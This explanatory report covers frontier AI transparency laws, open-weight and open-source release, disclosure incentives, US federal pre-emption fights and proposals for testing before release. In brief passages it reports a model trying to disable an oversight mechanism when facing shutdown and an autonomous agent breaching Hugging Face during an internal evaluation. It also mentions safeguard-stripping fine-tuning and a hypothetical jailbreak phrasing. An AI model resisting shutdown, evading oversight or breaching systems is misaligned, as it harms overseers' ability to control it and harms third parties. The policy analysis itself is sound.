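# Transparency requirements for frontier AI developers and the choice between open and closed release

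## What frontier developers can disclose and what they can release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a company that trains one is a frontier developer. Frontier models include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best systems improve from month to month, so a model stays at the frontier only for a while. Legislators who need a fixed threshold usually base it on the amount of computing power used in training.

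Outsiders know little about frontier models beyond what the developers tell them. Some governments have responded with transparency requirements, which legally require developers to disclose how they test their models, what risks they find and what goes wrong. Some people also propose that developers publish the models themselves, so that anyone can download, examine and change them.

Few companies train frontier models, because doing so takes large sums of money, specialised chips and scarce expertise. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a law review article, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi-language news report, counts 44 major models released by four of these firms in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and seven from Meta. Competitors abroad include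 Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The strongest models that anyone can download come overwhelmingly from China, according to a Mozilla assessment described in Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

### Disclosure and release

The word "openness" can refer to two different acts, disclosure and release. Disclosure means telling people about a model and how its developer made it, while release means giving them the model itself or some of its parts.

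A developer can disclose a good deal about a model without releasing it, or do the reverse. Anthropic publishes the principles it trains Claude to follow and the standing instructions it gives the model, as the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo noted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), but it does not let anyone download Claude. Mistral let anyone download an early model, Mistral 7B, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, declined to give details of the training data "due to the highly competitive nature of the field" (cited by Nobel and colleagues).

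What a developer can share depends on how a model is trained and used. In training, a program running on specialised chips processes a large body of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. In use, a customer's request typically passes through safety filters, and a second program then applies the weights to it to produce an answer. This produces logs, and sometimes a record of something going wrong.

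| Part | What it consists of | Who can use it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model; engineers can adapt it or strip out its safeguards |
| Code | The programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it | Engineers need the running code to operate the weights; researchers need the training code to repeat or vary the training |
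| Training data | Text, images and other material | Researchers can trace biases and check whether test questions leaked into training; authors can look for their own works |
| Training method | Settings, stages of training, the rules of conduct the developer trains in | Rivals can copy it; users can tell an intended behaviour from a fault |
| Test results | Findings on dangerous abilities and on how well safeguards hold | Regulators, customers and researchers can judge the risk, provided they also learn how the developer ran the tests |
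| Usage data | Logs of what people ask for and what the model does | Researchers can study misuse and social effects, within the limits of users' privacy |
| Incident records | Accounts of failures, security breaches and harm | Authorities can respond; other developers can avoid the same mistake |

Weights are useful only to someone who has them, because nobody could run a model from a description of its several hundred billion numbers. Test results and incident records are information, so a developer can only disclose them. A developer can either disclose or release its training data and methods. For example, it can publish its dataset, or describe the contents and withhold the files.

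Nobel and colleagues trace the habit of sorting AI systems into "open" and "closed" to the history of software, where source code was nearly everything that mattered because whoever had it could inspect, repair and build on the program. In AI, the code is one component among several and often a minor one. They want policymakers to ask what is open, how open it is and for what purpose. They also count computing hardware as a component, and it never comes with the download, so a university that gets a very large model's weights for free still has to find the chips to run it.

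### From internal use to open source

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before public release or without one. Staff may use the model to write software, run experiments or help build its successor, without outsiders knowing it exists. Almost every model is deployed internally for some time. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model, went on sale on 9 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Presumably, only Anthropic and the testers it invited could use the model for part of the time between those dates. In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo worried that a company could build a system with world-changing capabilities almost entirely in secret, and they thought the status quo was already too close to that.

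The usual next step is a paid interface. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6.2 Astra this way, at $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends and $40 for every million that the model returns. Because the customer never receives the weights, the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse, cut off an account, and change or withdraw the model.

A developer cannot take back the answers its model has already given. A customer can collect many of them and train another model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. Developers distil their own large models to make small, cheap ones. A competitor who distils someone else's model acquires part of its ability without access to the weights, so keeping the weights secret only partly protects a model.

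Some developers also offer more capabilities to a smaller group of customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Such a tool can help attackers break into a program as well as help defenders repair it.

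All the models named so far in this range are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's own products or interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall public weights, because people copy and share them indefinitely. Users can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data, which can remove its safeguards at little cost. Even well-meaning users may weaken the safeguards by accident. Licence terms do not make up for the loss of control. Meta's licence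 prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly used its models for military purposes.

The most open form of release is open-source AI, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, its code and enough about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. On 3 September 2026 the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM released six models named K2 Horizon, the largest with 375 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). IFM's founder, Eric Xing, says in CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* that the release includes the training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training). Researchers can use the checkpoints to retrace how the model developed. The American research institute Ai2 made a similar release a year earlier and advertises "full traceability back to training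 data" in *Olmo 3*. At the end of November 2026 Ai2 announced a further week of fully open releases.

### Why most "open" models are open-weight

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Because people need the right materials to exercise these freedoms, a release must include the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information".

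Data information is a compromise. A developer must describe all the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not release all of it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes three kinds of data. The developer must share data it may lawfully reshare, name the source of data that is publicly available or for purchase, and describe in detail data it cannot share, such as medical records. The definition thus requires release of the weights and code but, for part of the data, only disclosure.

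Some critics consider this too lax and want all training data published, because nobody can fully reproduce a model without it. The Open Source Initiative replies that such a rule would exclude open-source AI from medicine and limit it to the small amount of data that anyone may redistribute.

Most developers do not accept even this compromise. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, five passed, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and Ai2's OLMo. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The organisation calls these results a learning exercise and does not issue certifications. Two years later, in September 2026, Mozilla assessed 16 notable releases and found that none came with the complete data recipe, according to Tech.eu.

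Developers have several reasons to withhold information about their training data or the data itself. The European Union's copyright exceptions for text and data mining let a company train on protected works but not redistribute them, as All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, explains. Privacy law restricts personal records in a similar way. Disclosure can also increase the risk of lawsuits. OpenAI faces several from authors who accuse it of training on their books, and a published list of sources would make further claims easier to bring. Mistral gave competition as its reason.

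Copyright and privacy law can explain why a company withholds its data, but they explain much less well why it withholds a description of the data, which is all the definition requires when the data cannot lawfully be shared. Competition and fear of litigation seem to better explain a score of zero out of 16.

Licences account for some of the remaining failures. Mistral Medium 3.5 has a modified version of a standard free licence, with an exception based on revenue. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes the licences of Llama and of Mistral's models as restrictive. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but according to the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, this does not mean that they meet its definition of open source AI.

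People still use "open source" and "open weight" interchangeably in everyday speech and in some official documents. Nobel and colleagues observe that the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan equates the two.

### Who receives a disclosure

Most public disclosure comes in two kinds of document. A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across its models. A system card describes a particular model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anyone can read these documents, including journalists, independent scientists, rival firms and would-be attackers, so developers leave some information out.

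A confidential report to a regulator can include details that would be dangerous to publish. Suppose a company finds a way of phrasing requests that defeats its model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Publishing the phrasing would give it to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A regulator could receive it privately and ask what the company is doing about the problem. The public would then have to trust officials to read such reports, understand them and act on them.

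Both the public and the regulator still depend on the developer's account. A third-party audit checks that account. An independent body inspects records, interviews staff or tests the model, then states whether the developer does what it claims or what the law requires. In the example, the auditor would try the phrasing again after the repair. The public may see only the auditor's conclusion, and the value of that conclusion depends on how much the auditor could examine and on who chose and paid the auditor.

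Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal combined some of these channels. Companies would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability in a model under development, possibly anonymously through the federal AI Safety Institute. They would also publish their safety cases, which are their arguments that a model will not cause catastrophe, with trade secrets blacked out, so that outside scientists could criticise them. No official would have to approve these documents. Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted legal protection for employees who report violations or extreme risks, since an employee may know what the published account omits.

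### From shared research to the first disclosure laws

For most of the 2010s, the leading laboratories published their methods much as university researchers do. In 2017, Google's scientists published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI released the full weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, after holding them back for some months for fear of misuse. In 2020, it offered GPT-3 only through a paid interface but still published a paper on how it had trained the model. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method from its technical report, giving competition and safety as the reasons. In October 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that the most advanced research took place inside a few companies, which rarely published it.

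On 18 July 2023 Meta launched Llama 2 with downloadable weights. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) dates the present period from that launch but says the model was never open source. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), Chinese laboratories built on Llama at first and soon trained competitive models of their own. In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model so capable and efficient that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, then began to publish weights as well.

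Among American firms, OpenAI moved toward open release and Meta moved away from it. Within days of the market shock, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and in August 2025 it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, long the most prominent advocate of open release, wrote in July 2025 that his company would have to be careful about what it opened. Meta offers its new Muse Ember through its own paid interface, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

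Legislators first tried to regulate conduct. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue those who failed to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. Ball and Kokotajlo still disagreed about the bill, but both thought transparency had fewer drawbacks and a better chance of wide support. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which rests mainly on disclosure. The European Union's first duties for general-purpose models had taken effect that August, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December.

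## The case for compulsory disclosure and the case against it

Legislators, customers and outside scientists have to judge a frontier model from whatever its developer chooses to tell them, and the first disclosure laws are a response to this problem. Supporters of compulsory disclosure think developers have too much discretion over what they reveal. Opponents argue that the burdens of a legal duty would outweigh its benefits, or that the government has no right to impose one.

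### What supporters expect from disclosure

In their 2024 essay in *Time*, Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that an uninformed public could pass harmful laws or ignore a danger that called for action. Each of the leading companies had said it wanted society to settle AI policy democratically. Ball and Kokotajlo replied that people cannot deliberate about a technology when they don't know what the companies are building.

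The proposal was meant to keep the burden small. A company that announced a major new capability would not have to reveal how it had achieved it. The company would also publish the principles it trains its models to follow, so that outsiders could point out mistakes. The main argument for publishing them was democratic: once AI systems work throughout the economy and government, people deserve to know what goals those systems follow.

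*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses history to make a similar case. Governor Newsom requested the report in the month he vetoed SB 1047. Under its "trust but verify" approach, the state trusts developers to assess their own models, since they have most of the expertise, and makes sure that auditors, independent researchers and whistleblowers can check the results.

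Supporters of compulsory disclosure point to the tobacco and oil industries as warnings. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. Lawsuits eventually exposed the evidence, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly dismissed such forecasts as speculative.

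Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Some AI companies publish alarming findings about their own products. OpenAI, for instance, reported that its model o1 tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of the trials in which it believed it faced shutdown. But while independent scientists could link smoking to lung cancer by studying smokers, they cannot study a model that a company keeps to itself.

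Disclosure can also supply the evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. A disclosure law lets developers choose their own safety measures for now but makes them show the evidence behind those choices. The benefit depends on whether officials read that evidence and are willing to act on it.

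Some developers have asked for such a law. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed one that would cover only the largest developers. Each would publish a safety framework addressing two catastrophic risks: that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it causes serious harm by acting on its own against the intentions of its developer and users. Each would also publish a system card with every new model and certify that it follows its framework. The text of the proposal, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would also make a named officer responsible for each developer's safety framework. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, and a company would have 30 days to correct a violation.

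Anthropic also wanted to make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own framework. A company that breaks a voluntary promise, for example by releasing a model without the tests it promised, may have broken no law, which leaves the authorities little to enforce. Employees who report it may also lack protection because, as Bommasani and colleagues explain, many existing whistleblower protections apply only to reports of illegal conduct. Under Anthropic's proposal, falsely claiming to have run those tests would be a clear violation, and an employee could report it with legal protection. Anthropic, which has since changed its position, also argued that without a law, developers could withdraw their disclosures as their models became more powerful.

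### How far voluntary disclosure goes

A developer with a good safety record has a reason to publish it even if no law requires it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that this incentive can lead almost all sellers to disclose their quality. Suppose that each developer's safety quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that customers value a developer at its quality when they know it. If nobody discloses, customers value every developer at the average, 50, so developers above 50 gain by disclosing. Once they have, the average of the silent developers is 25, and those between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst developers have nothing to gain, and customers assume that any silent developer is one of them.

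In reality, disclosure has a cost, because staff have to compile the information, lawyers have to check it, and rivals may learn from it. Suppose this cost is c, measured on the same scale as quality. If every developer with quality below t stays silent, customers value each of them at the group's average, t/2. A developer at t does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 20, every developer below 40 stays silent.

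| Safety quality | Value after disclosing, less the cost of 20 | Value if silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 20 | Stay silent |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | Stay silent |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | Disclose |
| 90 | 70 | 20 | Disclose |

Silence benefits the worst developers, since customers value a silent developer of quality 10 at 20. It also weakens the incentive to improve. If that developer raises its quality to 30, it still does better to stay silent, so customers still value it at 20. If the law required every developer to disclose, the same improvement would raise its value to customers from 10 to 30.

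Even in this simple model, the law makes the 40% of developers who would have stayed silent pay for disclosure. That expense is worthwhile only if it leads to safer models or to better decisions by customers and regulators. A government could also lower the cost of disclosure, for example with a standard reporting form. If the form cut the cost from 20 to 10, only developers below 20 would stay silent, even without a law.

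All this assumes that claims are truthful and that people can check them. If a developer of quality 10 can claim 90 without consequences, customers will ignore such claims, and good developers will stop paying to make them. A law that requires developers to publish information but doesn't require anyone to verify it would have the same weakness.

Customers must also pay attention. If they assume that silence means nothing and value every silent developer at 50, only developers with a quality above 70 will find it worth 20 to disclose. Customers must care about the risk too. A company that buys a coding assistant suffers little if the same model helps a stranger build a weapon. If customers give safety only half the weight, developers with a quality of up to 80 stay silent.

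Finally, customers must know that a developer has something to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free, but half of all developers have never tested their models, and the untested models vary as much as the tested ones. A developer with poor results can then pass for one that has no results, so developers whose tests put them below about 41 will not disclose.

Nobody can measure safety on a scale from 0 to 100, so the model cannot predict how many real developers would stay silent. Before the disclosure laws, however, developers left a great deal out. Bommasani and colleagues report that 14 major developers averaged 47% on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index for information about risks, 31% for measures against them and 15% for what happens once people use the models. These scores measure how much developers published, so they cannot show whether those that published less were also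 less safe.

### The burden on smaller firms

In *AI Model Facts*, Perault opposes most disclosure mandates because of their effect on start-ups. He writes for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in them. He argues that companies have to spend heavily to avoid mistakes because governments punish inaccurate or incomplete disclosures. A large company can assign lawyers and policy staff to the work, but a start-up may have no lawyer, and its staff have to take time away from the product to comply. Perault expects such mandates to concentrate the market further.

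Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet for every new base model (a model that other companies can adapt for their own products). It could give the model's release date, the date its knowledge ends, the languages it supports, the developer's headquarters location, links to the terms of service and results on well-established performance tests. The developer would correct the sheet when it learned that an important item had changed. Companies that adapt someone else's model would not have to describe how the original developer trained it. Anything further, such as a safety framework, would remain voluntary. He expects companies to compete on transparency, as search and social media companies did when they began publishing reports on content moderation and government requests for data.

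The sheet would help someone choose a model for a task, but it would do little for a person worried about severe risks because it omits safeguards, incidents and tests for dangerous capabilities. The competition that Perault describes comes mainly from companies with something good to disclose, as the economic model predicts.

A simpler answer to his concern about cost is to exempt small companies. Anthropic suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The objection is much weaker against frontier-model laws with such an exemption, though it still applies to disclosure laws without one. But a company too small for the law may one day train a dangerous model, since DeepSeek's R1 showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators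 revise the thresholds regularly and, if necessary, change what the thresholds measure.

### Trade secrets and security

Detailed disclosures can help competitors and attackers. Bommasani and colleagues reply that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive commercial information to the government alone. On security, they argue that a developer can publicly describe a general type of risk, especially one that others have already demonstrated, but should report a specific weakness first to those who can fix it. Anthropic would let companies black out trade secrets and dangerous details if they briefly explain each omission.

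Bommasani and colleagues go further and argue that the industry is so secretive that it could disclose much more with little or no harm to competition or security. The low index scores show that the industry is secretive, but not that disclosing more would do so little harm. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal for announcing new capabilities, for example, a company would reveal only that its model could now do something, but a competitor would learn that the goal was achievable and might redouble its efforts. An anonymous announcement through a government body, an option they suggested, would hide the company's name but not the fact that someone had succeeded.

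A government that holds confidential reports also has to protect them from theft. These risks are good reasons to limit what developers publish and to secure what they send to officials, but weaker reasons to let developers withhold everything. Much of the useful information, such as whether a company ran a promised test, would not help a competitor or an attacker.

### Vague reports and penalties for candour

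Some critics think disclosure laws achieve too little. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to check whether they keep them. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions. Some scholars also describe "transparency washing", in which companies and governments pursue disclosure for its own sake and change nothing of substance.

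The objection is stronger because developers write the promises themselves. A promise to "take appropriate steps" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release, so enforcement gives a cautious legal department a reason to make the framework vaguer. A law can prescribe the topics a framework must cover, as Anthropic proposed, but a company can cover every topic and still commit to very little.

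Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear standards for what developers must report, public reports that journalists and researchers can examine, and independent checks. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, because many developers' terms of service forbid the tests those researchers would need to run. These additions would make disclosure much harder to fake, but ARI's criticism still applies to a law that lacks them.

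Disclosure can also penalise the developers who look hardest for faults. Suppose one company runs 200 tests on its model and finds six serious problems, while another runs 20 tests and finds none. If both publish only their findings, the more careful company looks worse. Journalists will write about its six problems, injured customers may cite them in court, and its managers may decide to test less next time.

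A legislator can reduce this penalty in several ways. If both companies must list the tests they ran, readers can see that the second has done little testing. The law can punish false statements but not honest reports of bad results, as Anthropic's proposal largely does. It can also keep some reports confidential. NASA, for example, collects confidential safety reports for the American aviation regulator, so that people can report problems without being publicly identified.

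*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that candour can even benefit those who disclose. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers indicated that thorough records of good governance can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. A careful AI developer might benefit in the same way. But nuclear operators have had their own insurance system since 1957, and AI developers have no comparable history to suggest that courts will reward an honest record. Until they have one, the fear of self-incrimination remains a serious objection to public reports of individual faults, though a weaker one to confidential reports.

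### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most likely to uphold a duty to disclose commercial information if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not unduly burdensome. Perault believes many proposed AI laws would fail this test. He relies on two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California.

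In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California requirement that companies assess the risk of children encountering harmful material online. It found the assessments highly subjective and held that the First Amendment applies even when a company gives its report only to the government. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law requiring social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderate content. The law would have made companies convey their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". Perault argues that a duty to speculate about a model's future dangers has the same defects.

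Bommasani and colleagues accept the legal test and advise legislators to ask for facts. A developer can state which tests it ran, what it found and when an incident took place without giving an opinion. But safety frameworks also contain many judgements, such as that the remaining risk is acceptable. Letting developers write their frameworks in their own words may not resolve this, because the social media companies had also written their own moderation policies.

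The objection is therefore weak against duties to report tests and incidents but much stronger against duties to assess risk. Letting developers report confidentially would not remove the objection, given the court's view of reports to the government. Neither decision concerned AI models, and judges may see testing whether a model can help with biological weapons as less political than moderating public debate.

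### State laws and federal pre-emption

Each state could pass a different disclosure law. Perault warns that start-ups might have to report safety data in some states, report copyright information in another, and print warning labels in yet another. Supporters of federal pre-emption, under which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, want a single set of national rules. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, fears that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026).

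Disclosure laws conflict less than many other laws because a company can usually write one report that satisfies the strictest state and publish it everywhere. By contrast, a company cannot obey both a state that bans a product feature and a state that requires it. According to Ziosi, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which makes a common report easier to write. Dealing with separate deadlines, definitions and regulators still costs money. This is a reason to prefer one good federal disclosure law to many state laws, but it has little bearing on whether developers should have to disclose anything.

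Congress has failed to agree on such a law. The Senate rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025 (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) summarises press reports from before the signing, according to which a federal task force would challenge state laws that it considered contrary to the First Amendment. The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it found onerous. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that, by April 2026, two federal agencies had missed their deadlines for expected documents and states did not know which laws they would have to defend.

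In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, states could not regulate how companies develop AI, but they could still regulate its use. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments, and licensed auditors would check their compliance every six months. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

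This would answer ARI's complaint about verification, at least in principle. Many opponents objected to the draft's accompanying freeze on state laws. The draft would have overridden a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États*, from the French technology site Clubic. Thirty-six state attorneys general had signed a joint statement against any broad pre-emption. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that a divided Congress would be unable to adapt the federal rules as AI changed. The draft's disclosure and audit duties, like the freeze, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

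The dispute is largely over whether federal law should set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than Congress does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. A Senate draft by the Republican Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflict with it, a narrower approach than the House draft's, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. By late November 2026, Trahan was reworking another text, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her co-author, Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, which improved the chances of a floor.

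A federal floor would give companies less of the uniformity they want, because states could still add their own duties. A federal ceiling would make it very important for Congress to get the rules right. The history of tobacco gives some reason for caution here too. Bommasani and colleagues recount that weaker federal rules overrode stronger state efforts to warn smokers.

### Self-policing

The Trump administration prefers to let developers police themselves. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audits. One practical advantage of self-policing is that companies can change a testing method as soon as they find a better one, while a legislature may take years. Anthropic warned in its own proposal that evaluation methods can become outdated within months.

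Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's new AI task force, said in October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk. He discussed independent auditors who would report to company boards, with officials able to verify compliance. The task force has also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the government takes part. Much of the case for disclosure is therefore conceded, but whether a company may refuse remains in dispute.

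Kupor also pointed to existing law on product liability. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), voluntary commitments can acquire some legal force through such law, because courts may come to treat them as the standard of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio would have cost little compared with the lost cargo.

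The owners of that cargo could at least sue for its value. Liability law takes effect after the damage, and it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. The catastrophes that the frontier laws address could cost far more than any developer owns. For such risks, the threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for giving the authorities information in time to act.

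## The case for testing and approval before release

Under a law that requires only disclosure, a developer can publish alarming test results and release the model anyway, and officials have no power to keep it off the market. Some legislators, researchers and developers now want to give them that power.

Proposals for testing and approval before release range from compulsory testing to full licensing. Compulsory testing requires someone to examine the model before release, but the developer still decides what to do about the results. If officials also have the power to block a release, it goes ahead unless they use it. Under full licensing, the developer cannot release the model until officials approve it.

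The idea of requiring approval before release predates the disclosure laws. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to put their largest models through a federal testing programme before selling them. Their bill covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. None of these proposals became law.

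### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had mixed feelings about SB 1047, and his company backed disclosure laws instead. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains why he now thinks those laws are not enough.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that models might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons. But nobody knew what form these risks would take, how to test for them or which safeguards would work. A law written then would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers. Anthropic had run into the same problem with its own voluntary safety rules. Amodei thinks that if a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, the ones that matter little may well take up 95% of the effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its rules much more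 easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

Disclosure suited that period because it would produce the evidence for a more precise law later. Amodei believes that evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to Anthropic's *Policy* page, found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. He thinks biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from models acting on their own may come soon after.

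He therefore wants a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three.

The government could then block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, but only on one of these four grounds. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

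The evidence in the essay is much stronger for cyberattacks than for the other risks. On biology and loss of control, Amodei mostly offers a forecast, and his 2024 reason for waiting still applies to a risk whose form is unclear. He would answer that Congress can take several years to act, so if it waits for proof, a law may come after the harm. The case on loss of control became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

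On 30 November, Amodei went further and proposed that companies assess risks before they even train or internally deploy an advanced model, and possibly wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also quotes critics who find this inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

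### The comparison with aviation

Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies the design of each new type of airliner before airlines may carry passengers in it. Frontier models resemble airliners in that they can harm many people at once, their customers cannot inspect them properly, and few companies can build them. The FAA can also ground a type that proves dangerous, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Amodei likewise wants the government to be able to reverse a release.

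But the FAA had certified the 737 MAX in the first place, after leaving much of the detailed checking to Boeing's own employees, who knew the design best. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, because most of the experts work for the developers.

Testing an AI model is harder in some respects than testing an aircraft. Engineers know what loads a wing must bear and can draw on a century of accident investigations. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, and people use them for an open-ended range of tasks. Aircraft certification deals mainly with accidents, whereas much of the danger from AI in cybersecurity and biology comes from people who intend harm.

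Certifying a new airliner takes years, but airlines then fly it for decades. A frontier model may have only months before a better one replaces it, so even a 60-day review uses up a good part of its commercial life. Unlike an airliner in a hangar, a model can also do damage before release. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

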